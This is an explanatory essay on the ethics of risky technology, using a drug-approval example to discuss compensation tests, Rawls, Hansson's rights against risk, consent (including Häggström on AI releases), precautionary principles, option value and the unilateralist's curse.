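*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that standard decision theory starts from a list of the possible states of the world, and doesn't try to deal with states that nobody has listed. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who expects surprises but can't say what they would be. She estimates a probability ξ(a) that an act *a* will lead to something her picture of the world can't explain, and puts a value v* on such surprises in general. If E(a) is the expected value of the outcomes she can describe, the value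 of the act is

ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · E(a)

Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance of such a surprise if she approves the drug and a 1 percent chance if she withholds it. If there is no surprise, approval is worth 900 lives and withholding is worth zero. If v* is the average value of a surprise, measured in lives, approval is worth 0.1v* + 0.9 × 900 = 0.1v* + 810, and withholding is worth 0.01v*. The two are equal when v* is −9,000, so she should approve the drug unless she thinks a surprise would, on average, be worse than losing 9,000 lives.

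To use the formula, she at least has to state what she is assuming. Her ignorance counts against the drug if she thinks surprises are usually bad, and in its favour if she has cases like Viagra in mind. In the model, she can also revise her estimate of how likely surprises are as she sees what happens. But it is hard to see what she could base v* on, since v* is the value of things she can't describe.

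DiGiovanni (2025) draws a more radical conclusion in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. He argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant, can't compare their options at all once they account for outcomes they haven't thought of. Their estimates are too vague to show that one strategy has better consequences than another.

One could object that this asks too much of a reason. A chess player who moves a knight to protect her king has a good reason for the move, even if a grandmaster would see why it loses. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) similarly replies to Lenman that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we can recommend them without tracing the effects of each act.

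But chess players know that protecting the king tends to work because they find out who wins. Regulators get similar feedback about drugs over a few years or decades, and can learn from it which kinds of trial to trust. Nobody has had feedback about how today's decisions will affect the year 3000. The objection is therefore much stronger for the regulator's table than for claims about the whole future, which DiGiovanni's argument is about.

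Even if DiGiovanni is right, the regulator has to approve the drug or withhold it. She can suspend judgement about which option is better overall, but she knows that 1,000 people will die this year without the drug, and that is still a reason to approve it.

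## Whether a favourable balance is enough

Suppose the regulator's figures are right and no surprises follow. Premise 3 implies that she should approve the drug, because 100 deaths are fewer than 1,000, and that she doesn't need to know who the 100 are. We can test this premise by changing who they are while keeping the totals the same.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease that would kill them all. The drug cures 900 and kills the other 100, who would have died at about the same time anyway. Or suppose, as before, that 10,000 patients have the disease and 1,000 would die of it. The drug cures those 1,000 but kills 100 who would have recovered. In a third case, the drug harms no patients, but fumes from the factory kill 100 of the million people who live nearby.

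| Who the 100 are | Deaths if she approves | Deaths if she withholds | People who end up worse off with the drug | People whose risk of death rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who would have died anyway | 100 | 1,000 | None | None |
| Patients who would have recovered | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | None |
| Neighbours who never take the drug | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 million |

Hardly anyone would object to the drug if the 100 were going to die anyway. Many people would object if the 100 were neighbours, though the number of deaths is the same. The doctrine of doing and allowing offers one explanation. But the neighbours could also complain that they bear the risk while other people get the benefit, and that nobody asked them.

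### Winners who could pay

By the 1930s, many economists had given up trying to compare one person's happiness with another's. They could still approve of a *Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. The drug counts as one if the 100 would have died anyway, but almost every real policy hurts someone.

In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way round this, which Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*. A change passes their test if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which had kept the price of grain high. Repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. Kaldor thought an economist only had to show that the gains were large enough to cover the landowners' losses, and that whether to compensate them was a political question.

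Suppose each of the 10,000 patients would pay up to $200,000 for the drug, or $2 billion in all. Each of the million neighbours has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from the fumes and would accept $800 to bear that risk, or $800 million in all. The patients could pay the neighbours in full and still be $1.2 billion ahead, so the drug passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, even if the neighbours are never paid.

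In *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the economist Amartya Sen (2000) calls such tests "either redundant or unconvincing". If the patients pay the neighbours, nobody considers themselves worse off and we don't need the test. If they don't pay, it is hard to see why the neighbours should accept the fumes because of money they might have received. Vilfredo Pareto, after whom economists named the Pareto improvement, seems to have agreed. According to Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), he held that compensation should count only if somebody actually pays it.

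Governments do sometimes compensate the people a technology harms. The United States taxes most routine vaccines and uses the money to compensate people injured by them. But nobody can compensate the dead. The neighbours would accept $800 because each of them will probably survive, and the 100 who die would hardly have accepted it had they known they would be among the dead.

The test also counts a rich person's dollar and a poor person's dollar equally, as Sen complains. If the neighbours were poor, they might accept $100 instead of $800. The drug would then pass by a wider margin, and a company that wanted its drug to pass easily would build its factory in a poor district.

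The test can even contradict itself, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose Adam thinks an apple is worth two loaves of bread, while Eve thinks a loaf is worth two apples. Under policy X, Adam gets 2 apples, and Eve gets 10 apples and 6 loaves. Under policy Y, Adam gets 6 apples and 10 loaves, and Eve gets 2 loaves.

Moving from X to Y helps Adam and hurts Eve. But Adam could give Eve his 10 loaves. He would still have 6 apples, compared with 2 under X, and she would have 12 loaves, which she prefers to what she had under X. So the move passes the test. Moving from Y back to X helps Eve and hurts Adam, but she could give him her 10 apples. She would still have 6 loaves, compared with 2 under Y, and he would have 12 apples, which he prefers to what he had under Y. So moving back passes the test as well.

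Scitovsky suggested approving a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. Feldman notes that a change and its reversal can't both pass when there is only one good, or when relative prices stay the same. This contradiction therefore matters little for a single drug, but it could matter for a technology such as the railway, which changed the prices of nearly everything.

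### One person's loss and another's gain

Rawls's complaint that utilitarians treat a whole society as one person is called the *separateness of persons* objection. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, a page from an online textbook on utilitarianism, gives the example of going to the dentist, where the person who bears the pain also gets the benefit. The factory's neighbours, by contrast, get no benefit from their pain.

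In the first chapter of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls proposes another way to choose principles for a society. He imagines people choosing them behind a *veil of ignorance*, where nobody knows whether they will be rich or poor, or what talents they will have. Rawls thinks they would refuse to risk a lasting loss merely because others would gain more. They would insist on equal basic rights and allow inequalities only if these benefited everyone, especially the worst off.

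The veil of ignorance may not help the neighbours, though. Someone who doesn't know whether she is a patient or a neighbour has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying if the regulator withholds the drug, and about 1 in 10,000 if the regulator approves it. She would probably want it approved. Rawls could answer that he meant his principles for the basic institutions of society, not for single drugs, and that people behind the veil shouldn't gamble on probabilities. But according to Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the long debate about Rawls's book has shown that we can't assume everyone behind the veil would handle risk by the same rule.

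The utilitarian R. M. Hare denied that he was ignoring the separateness of persons. In a passage quoted in the blog post *sacrifice and separate persons* (2005), he argued that caring equally about everyone just means giving equal weight to their interests, as a prudent person does with her own present and future interests. This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians forget the neighbours, since the regulator's table includes all of them. It is a weaker answer to Rawls, who asked why a patient's gain should make up for a neighbour's loss at all, because Hare assumes that it can when he gives their interests equal weight.

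### When one person may put another at risk

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that people, such as the neighbours, have a right not to be put at risk by what others do. He thinks other considerations can override this right, and he asks when they do.

They must override it fairly often, because driving puts everyone nearby at some risk of death. The right could apply only above a certain probability, but Robert Nozick, a defender of strong individual rights, saw a difficulty with this. If stealing even a pin violates someone's rights, it is hard to explain why imposing a small chance of death doesn't. Another possibility is to allow the risk but require compensation. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, argues that both solutions face serious practical problems.

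Hansson tries a series of rules instead. If we allow a risk whenever the benefit to anyone outweighs it, we are back at premise 3. If the benefit has to go to the person at risk, you could stop any stranger from driving in your town, because all you get from the stranger's driving is danger and exhaust fumes. Drivers can reply that you may drive too, so you all put each other at risk and all gain.

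People also exchange different kinds of risk. You may live beside a factory whose product you never use, while someone who does use it lives beside a factory that makes something you need. Hansson therefore considers allowing a risk if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. But this would permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be on its own. So he adds that the system must be equitable, which gives everyone exposed to risk a claim to a fair share of the advantages.

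Under this rule, the regulator might be able to justify the drug to the factory's neighbours, because they could catch the disease one day and they use other medicines made in other towns. If all the factories are in one poor district whose residents can't afford the medicines, she can't justify the drug to them.

Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and it leaves a large gap, because almost any project belongs to some system that benefits nearly everyone. A careless company could say that its neighbours gain from technology as a whole, which is true but doesn't excuse a factory with no filter on its chimney. The rule needs a further condition, perhaps that the system couldn't provide the same benefits with less risk.

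Hansson would sometimes accept more deaths for the sake of fairness. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion just after fixing it. The manager can instead let the gas out, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 1-in-1,000 chance of being poisoned to death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 with the repair and 10 with the release. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still let the gas out, to avoid treating one man so unfairly.

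Nine extra deaths seem a lot to accept for this, especially as the neighbours haven't agreed to anything either. But the manager could ask the repairman to volunteer. If he agreed, there would be little reason to complain that sending him is unfair, even though his chance of dying would be just as high.

### Asking everyone

A factory manager can ask one repairman to consent to a risk, but it is harder to ask a million neighbours. If each of them had a veto, one refusal would stop the factory. Hansson points out that you could also veto other people's driving, and they could veto your coal fire. If everyone could block everyone else in this way, nearly every large project would stop.

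Medical ethics requires *informed consent*, which means a doctor must explain a treatment and the patient may refuse it. Hansson (2006) argues in *Informed Consent Out of Context* that this requirement doesn't apply well to engineering projects, partly because planners can't say precisely who will be affected. His more important reason is that asking for consent presents people with a finished plan. He thinks they should take part earlier, while there is still time to develop alternatives. The factory's neighbours might well have suggested a filter, or another site.

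In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström applies the problem to AI. He imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. You would of course refuse the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the AI model GPT-5. Häggström thinks Altman has more reason for restraint than the driver, because nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe from AI, far more is at stake, and the driver at least asks his passengers.

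The larger stakes don't clearly do so, because a useful AI model may do far more good than saving five minutes. The taxi example also doesn't show that consent matters, because the jump's expected harm already outweighs its benefit. For a passenger with forty years left to live, a 1 percent chance of death means an expected loss of 146 days, compared with five minutes saved.

To test whether consent matters, suppose your father is having a heart attack in the back seat, and waiting for the bridge would raise his chance of dying by 10 percentage points. Jumping exposes four people to a 1 percent risk of death each, so the total now favours jumping, with 0.04 expected deaths against 0.1 for waiting. But if your sister begs the driver not to jump, he seems to have a reason to stop that isn't included in the total. In a taxi, she could also get out and let the others jump, but people who object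 to a dangerous AI model have no way to avoid the risk.

Häggström argues that AI companies need democratic consent, through elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters understand them. Writing in August 2025, he saw neither condition being met. He doesn't conclude that everyone should have a veto over AI, and he accepts that vetoes would have prevented the technological progress that made people richer.

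A vote can't fully replace individual consent. A majority of patients could vote to build the factory next to a minority of neighbours, who would have as much to complain about as before. American voters also can't consent on behalf of people in India, who would die in the same catastrophe. Still, a government that has to win a vote must explain the risk to people who may bear it, whereas a company can avoid doing so.

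#### Consent to doing nothing

People don't consent to the harms of inaction either. If the regulator withholds the drug, 1,000 patients die without having been asked. If she may not impose any harm without the victims' consent, and withholding the drug counts as imposing harm, then both of her options are forbidden. Hansson similarly argues that a rule requiring actual consent is of little help when every option carries some risk and everyone claims a right to avoid the risks that others want to impose.

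One could answer that we need people's consent only for what we do to them. The neighbours have a right not to be poisoned, while the patients may have no right to a drug. Hansson's right is likewise a right against risks from other people's actions. But this answer makes the argument from consent depend on the doctrine of doing and allowing, so anyone who rejects the doctrine can reject the argument. The argument also counts against the regulator if she seizes a drug that patients have agreed to take, since they never agreed to the seizure.

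The same goes for AI. People it might kill haven't agreed to the risk, nor have people with diseases it might cure agreed to wait. Häggström's proposal has the advantage that both groups could vote. But it doesn't guarantee restraint, because the voters might choose the risk.

### Putting the objections into the sum

Consequentialists can accept many of these complaints and still hold that we should choose the option with the best total consequences. Sen does this by counting more things as consequences. He readily says that a government's policies resulted in violations of civil rights, as India's did during the Emergency of the 1970s, and counts those violations as bad effects. Even opponents of India's Narmada dam, which would bring water to many people and flood the homes of many others, asked for a more complete total when they argued that the planners had left out "human costs".

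Suppose that killing a neighbour violates her rights, and that this violation is as bad as *r* deaths, in addition to her own. Approving the drug is then as bad as 100 + 100*r* deaths, and withholding it is as bad as 1,000. Approval is better if *r* is below 9 and worse if it is above 9.

We may never agree on *r*. Sen doesn't think we need to, because he requires only that we not choose an option when a better one is available. If reasonable values of *r* run from 5 to 15, neither approving nor withholding is clearly better. But suppose a filter on the chimney would reduce the neighbours' deaths to 10 but make the drug scarcer, so that 50 patients die. Approving the drug with the filter scores 60 + 10*r*, which is between 110 and 210. That is better than both other options for every value in the range, so the regulator can choose it without settling on *r*.

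By counting rights in this way, Sen concedes that a table of deaths is not enough. Rawls thought such a reply also gives up the classical version of utilitarianism, in which we first decide what is good, without any idea of what is right, and then call an act right if it produces the most good. He pointed out that anyone who counts a fair distribution as one of the goods is already using an idea about what is right. The same seems true of rights, because the regulator can't count violations until she knows which rights people have, and premise 3 doesn't list them.

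Sen agrees with deontologists only in part. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, the warrior Arjuna hesitates before a battle because so many people will die, and Krishna tells him to do his duty whatever the results. Sen rejects this advice and any duty that holds regardless of consequences.

#### Extra weight for the worst off

Another reply is to give a benefit more weight when it goes to someone who is worse off, which philosophers call *prioritarianism*. For example, we could value a life at the square root of its length in years. A patient who lives to 81 instead of 64 then gains 9 − 8 = 1 point, and a neighbour who dies at 36 instead of 81 loses 9 − 6 = 3 points.

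Suppose the drug saves 280 such patients and kills 100 such neighbours. It gains 280 × 17 = 4,760 years of life and loses 100 × 45 = 4,500, so a regulator who adds up years would approve it. If she uses the square roots instead, it gains 280 points and loses 300, so she would withhold it. If it saved 1,000 patients, she would approve it by either method.

Michael Otsuka argues in *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* that prioritarianism fails to take the separateness of persons seriously, in much the same way as utilitarianism. It seems to do better because it accepts that equal benefits can differ in importance, depending on who gets them. Part of the trouble, as he and Alex Voorhoeve had argued earlier, is that prioritarians give extra weight to benefits to the worse off even when only one person is involved. Suppose a patient will die at 57 without surgery, and with it has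 an even chance of dying at 36 or living to 81. Surgery gives her the longer life on average, 58.5 years. But if each life is scored by the square root of its length, surgery averages 7.5 points, against about 7.55 without it. A doctor who went by these scores would therefore refuse her the surgery, though nobody else has anything to lose.

#### Rights as useful rules

Rawls also describes how utilitarians explain rights. In their view, experience shows that people do better overall by following certain rules strictly and breaking them only in exceptional cases. Even excessive respect for rights can be useful, because it counteracts our tendency to violate them when we shouldn't.

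This makes sense for a regulator who depends on companies for her figures. Suppose ten companies each say that their drug will save 1,000 patients and kill 100 neighbours. Each drug does kill 100 neighbours, but only one saves any patients, and it saves the promised 1,000. If she approves all ten, she saves 1,000 patients and kills 1,000 neighbours, so a flat ban on killing neighbours would do just as well. If false reports were any more common, the ban would do better.

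Utilitarians who give this reply concede that judging each technology by its own balance can lead to a worse total. But they still justify the ban by its results, so they have no obvious reason to keep it if the regulator can check the figures and knows that this drug will save 1,000 people. Rawls complained that utilitarians treat our convictions about rights as a "socially useful illusion". The neighbours think they have a right not to be poisoned because of what other people owe them, so it would be odd to base that right on companies' tendency to exaggerate.

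### Better sums or something else

Suppose an illegal factory is about to kill 200 people, and the regulator can stop it only by licensing another factory that will kill 100 different people. If she objects to poisoning neighbours because she counts rights violations as very bad effects, she should grant the licence, since that leads to fewer violations. If she still refuses, she doesn't think the total effects determine what she should do. Sen would allow one exception, because he thinks people may evaluate outcomes partly from their own position, so she could treat deaths for which she is responsible as worse than deaths that others cause. But then the best outcome for her to bring about may differ from the best one for somebody else to bring about, and a single table can't determine what everyone should do.

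Many objections to a favourable balance only change the calculation. The patients could pay the neighbours, or the regulator could give more weight to people who are badly off, count violations of rights, or compare general rules instead of single drugs. Someone who accepts premise 3 can accept all of these changes.

Rawls and Hansson deny that a favourable balance is enough. They want a justification that the regulator could give to each person who bears the risk, and "it saves 900 lives on balance" does not by itself give a neighbour a reason to accept that risk. Häggström's objection concerns who may decide. He would say that an AI company needed the public's permission to go ahead even if it had added up all the consequences correctly.

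## Precaution, irreversible harm and the option to wait

Nobody can add up all the consequences of a new technology correctly, and some mistakes are much harder to undo than others. A country that releases the wrong insect may never get rid of it, whereas a city that buys the wrong buses can sell them. Many people think this is a reason to hold back when we don't know what a technology will do, even if its benefits seem to outweigh its harms.

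### Weak and strong precaution

The *precautionary principle* is roughly the idea that we should guard against a possible harm before anyone has proved it will happen. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

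Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is a rule against inaction, although people often think of precaution as not acting. A government that lets a factory go on polluting can't defend itself by saying that the science isn't settled. It can leave the factory open only if it has a better reason.

The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up at a meeting in Wisconsin, is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and doesn't require measures to be cost-effective. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, so if the evidence is unclear, the decision goes against the factory. Some campaigners went further. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate subcommittee that the principle means preventing risky activities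 "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is much closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Officials must compare the likely consequences of acting and of not acting, in the short and long term, though they should give health more weight than money. They must not aim for zero risk, and they must review each measure as new evidence comes in. The Commission came close to stating premise 2 when it wrote that the decision to do nothing "may be a response in its own right".

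### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts weak versions of the principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, but calls them truisms. They may be more useful than that label suggests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that people have often argued against regulating a harmful activity because nobody had conclusively proved the harm. Sunstein cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that we should take no costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem.

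He criticizes the strong form, which he takes to demand strict controls on anything that might harm people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that this principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including inaction. A regulator who followed it could neither approve the drug nor withhold it, since either choice might kill people.

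His examples include a dispute in 2001 over whether the American government should lower the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The change would cost more than $200 million a year and might save between 5 and 112 lives a year. The lower limit could also do harm, even though it seemed the cautious choice. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug wells with even more arsenic in them.

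Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, they worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and they assume that nature is benign. So they picture the victims of a new pesticide but not the people who go hungry when insects eat the crop.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of regulating and of not regulating are seldom equal. The first point is true of the Rio Declaration, but not of the campaigners' demand for proof that no damage would occur. The second may well be true, but someone still has to compare the two dangers to find out which is greater, as premise 3 requires.

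Other defenders want to ignore any risk for which the evidence falls below some threshold. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel replies that the contradiction returns whenever the harms of regulating also pass the threshold, as they do for the drug. He also rejects an appeal to the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that harm we cause counts for more than harm we allow. A government that bans a chemical is acting, so the doctrine would weigh against new regulation.

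### Precaution against catastrophes

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to save the precautionary principle by limiting it to a few cases. He started from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, this is far too cautious. If one option yields 7 or 6 points and another yields 15 or 5, following maximin means choosing the first, which gives up a possible 8 points to avoid losing 1.

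Gardiner borrowed conditions from Rawls under which the rule makes more sense. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, they are:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
2. We care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

Suppose a spacecraft brings back soil from Mars, and nobody can say how likely it is to contain a microbe that could kill us. Scientists could open the container in an ordinary laboratory or spend a little more on a sealed one. All four conditions hold, so they should use the sealed laboratory. The conditions don't hold for the regulator's drug, because she knows the probabilities and shouldn't treat 1,000 lives as a minor gain. If leaving a technology undeveloped could also end in catastrophe, no option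 guarantees an acceptable minimum, and Gardiner's principle can't be used to choose between them.

This version has won some support. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) observes that writers increasingly favour a precautionary principle for possible catastrophes. Even Sunstein accepted one in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), partly because politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future.

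Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means an expected loss of 8,000 lives, so someone who went by expected value would choose the sealed laboratory without needing a special principle. The fourth condition is also hard to apply. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that writers on precaution all seem to agree that a threat must be realistic. But it is difficult to judge whether a threat is realistic without some idea of its probability, which the first condition rules out.

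People who focus on bad outcomes can also disagree about which choice is cautious. In a case from Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and scientists have three theories about what would happen if we treated it with a chemical. The death of the lake would count as 12 points of harm, and the chemical's effect on animals that drink the water would count as 5.

| Option | The treatment works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
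|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the lake | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Leave it alone | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, we should leave the lake alone, since −12 is better than −17. But some economists prefer to minimise *regret*, the gap between what we get and the best we could have had. If we treat the lake, our regret is at most 5 points, but if we leave it alone and the treatment would have worked, our regret is 7. Under this rule, we should treat the lake.

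### Precautions that don't defeat themselves

Steel keeps the principle for ordinary cases and adds a consistency test. In his account, applying the principle means specifying a harm, how much evidence of that harm we need, and a precaution. The precaution is justified only if the same version of the principle doesn't also count against it. If several precautions pass, we should choose the least costly.

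Suppose a food dye causes cancer in rats, and officials follow the rule "don't do anything that we have laboratory evidence could kill people". They can ban the dye, because there is no evidence that anyone will die from eating paler sweets. Now suppose the chemical that causes cancer in rats is a preservative, and laboratory tests show that meat without it soon grows deadly bacteria. The rule counts against both allowing the preservative and banning it, so officials need a different rule, such as "replace a dangerous chemical if a safer one will do the same job".

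Steel's test answers Sunstein's charge that precaution forbids everything, and it can also rule out some appeals to precaution. He suggests, for example, that if no version of the principle could consistently recommend the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nobody could justify the invasion as a precaution.

But a rule with a threshold treats all harms above the threshold alike. If a regulator's rule covers any loss of life, it doesn't help her decide about the drug, because the 100 deaths from approving it and the 1,000 deaths from withholding it both trigger the rule. If her rule covers only harms of more than 500 deaths, she has to approve the drug as a precaution. That seems sensible, but she would probably have chosen 500 only after looking at the totals.

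### The proactionary principle

*The Proactionary Principle* (2005), by the futurist Max More, shifts the burden of proof to people who want to restrict a technology, because he considers the freedom to innovate very valuable. He says they should also count the benefits we would lose without the technology, and treat natural risks in the same way as technological ones. He thinks that if earlier generations had widely applied the precautionary principle, we would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

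That may be true of the strong form, but the Rio Declaration probably wouldn't have stopped anyone from chlorinating water. More's own principle isn't neutral either, because it puts known threats before hypothetical ones and immediate threats before distant ones. In 1974, when chemists first warned that chlorofluorocarbons might destroy the ozone layer, the threat was hypothetical and distant. An official who followed *The Proactionary Principle* would have had good reason to deal with other threats first, while the chemicals built up in the atmosphere.

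The Wingspread group and More both tell decision-makers to consider "no action" as an alternative, but they disagree about who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive. Deciding who loses also affects how much evidence there will be, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A company that must show its weedkiller is safe has a reason to pay for tests, whereas one that can sell it until somebody proves it dangerous may prefer not to find out. But a small company with a safe weedkiller may not be able to afford the tests.

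### What waiting is worth

A burden of proof settles what to do while the evidence is poor, but often we could also get better evidence before deciding. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, showed how to put a value on waiting to decide. If we leave a forest standing, we can still clear it next year, but we can't undo clearing it now.

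*Option value* is the gain from keeping a choice open until we know more. (Environmental economists call this "quasi-option value" because they had already used "option value" for something else.) Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be worth +100 or −80 points, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Waiting a year loses 5 points but reveals which value is correct.

| Course | If the technology is good | If it is bad | Expected value |
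|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +100 | −80 | +10 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | +95 | −5 | +45 |

Waiting is worth 35 points more than building now. It loses 5 points but avoids a loss of 80 in half of the cases, which is worth 40 on average. Someone who compared only building now with never building would build now, because it is the better of those two options.

As the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* stresses, the calculation still uses expected values. The argument therefore doesn't rely on any special fear of bad outcomes, and anyone who accepts the expected version of premise 3 has to accept it. It also counts against a permanent ban, which is worth 45 points less than waiting.

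#### When waiting is a mistake

A few changes to the example make it better to build now:

| Change | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals nothing | 10 | 5 |
| Waiting costs 60 points instead of 5 | 10 | −10 |
| There is a 90 percent chance that it will be too late to build next year | 10 | 0 |
| People can withdraw a bad technology after losing only 6 points | 47 | 45 |

With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better if the delay loses less than 40 points, or if the chance of missing the opportunity is below 70 percent. Waiting can be better even if the information is imperfect. If a year of research gives the right answer only 70 percent of the time, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 80 − 5 = 18 points, which is still more than 10. At 60 percent it is worth only 9. Models of when to launch advanced AI use the same kind of comparison with many more variables.

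Waiting can also do irreversible harm. People sometimes argue that governments should delay cutting carbon emissions until climate science improves, because they can't recover money spent on unnecessary cuts. The OECD replies that we can't recover from some of the warming either. Similarly, a regulator who delays a drug for a year can still approve it later, but that won't help the patients who die in the meantime.

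Economists have seldom measured option value for environmental decisions, so it is hard to judge how much it matters in practice. One study of forests in Costa Rica, which the OECD describes, found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

### Learning too late

The example assumes that we can learn about a technology without building it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher made this assumption too. In their model, people learn more over time whether or not anyone develops the land. That is plausible for a forest, since biologists can study it while it stands, but less so for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

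David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called *Collingridge's dilemma*. He mentions a British royal commission from the early days of the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. Fifty years later people knew about the accidents, fumes and traffic jams, but they had already built suburbs where people needed a car.

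Since we can't expect to foresee the harm, Collingridge thought we should prefer technologies that are easy to correct and avoid depending too heavily on any one of them, rather than stop inventing things. In the table above, this means reducing the loss from 80 points to about 6.

One way to do this is to start small. Suppose we can learn nothing by waiting, but a one-year trial at one-twentieth of full scale would show whether the technology is good. The delay loses us 5 points, as before. If the technology is good, we build the rest and gain 100 points in all. If it is bad, we lose 4 points and stop. The trial is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 4 − 5 = 43 points, nearly as much as waiting was worth when we could learn everything by waiting.

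More's advice to learn by acting works well in a case like this, but less well when the harm appears only on a large scale or after a long time. A small trial of the car wouldn't have produced a traffic jam, and a few thousand refrigerators wouldn't have damaged the ozone layer enough for anyone to notice.

A technology can sometimes be withdrawn even after it is widely used. By the 1980s chlorofluorocarbons were in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans all over the world, yet in 1987 governments agreed to cut production, and they later agreed to end it. It helped that chemical companies could make substitutes. Predicting whether a technology will be hard to withdraw therefore requires asking what could replace it, as well as how many people will use it.

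### When anyone can go ahead alone

So far we have assumed that one person or body decides whether to wait. Often several can each go ahead without the others' agreement. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that this makes mistakes more likely, even if everybody means well.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes a hypothetical case in which scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the details might help people defend against such a virus, or help someone make a weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

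When any member of a group can act alone, the group tends to act too often, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. This is called the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose any of five scientists could publish a result that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so there is about a 41 percent chance that at least one of them publishes. With twenty scientists, that chance rises to about 88 percent.

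Requiring everyone's agreement, the obvious remedy, can be just as bad. Suppose an act is equally likely to be worth +100 or −80, and each of five people has a 90 percent chance of judging it correctly in either case.

| Who decides | Chance that a good act goes ahead | Chance that a bad act goes ahead | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 90% | 10% | 41 |
| Any one of the five | Nearly 100% | 41% | 34 |
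| A majority of the five | 99% | 1% | 49 |
| All five together | 59% | Nearly 0% | 30 |

Giving everyone a veto does slightly worse than letting anyone go ahead, because the most pessimistic person decides. A majority vote does best, but only if the five make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty study, they will make the same mistake, and a majority will do no better than one person.

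Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should share their evidence and reasoning or, if they can't, defer to what the group as a whole would decide. The others' judgments are also evidence. If one of the five thinks the act is good and knows that the other four think it is bad, the odds that she is right are only 1 to 729 on these assumptions. If she has better evidence than the others, she should show it to them before she acts.

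If the act is bad and she holds back, the chance of harm falls from certainty to 34 percent, which is the chance that at least one of the other four will go ahead (1 − 0.9⁴). She would therefore be wrong to say that there is no point in holding back because somebody else will do it anyway.

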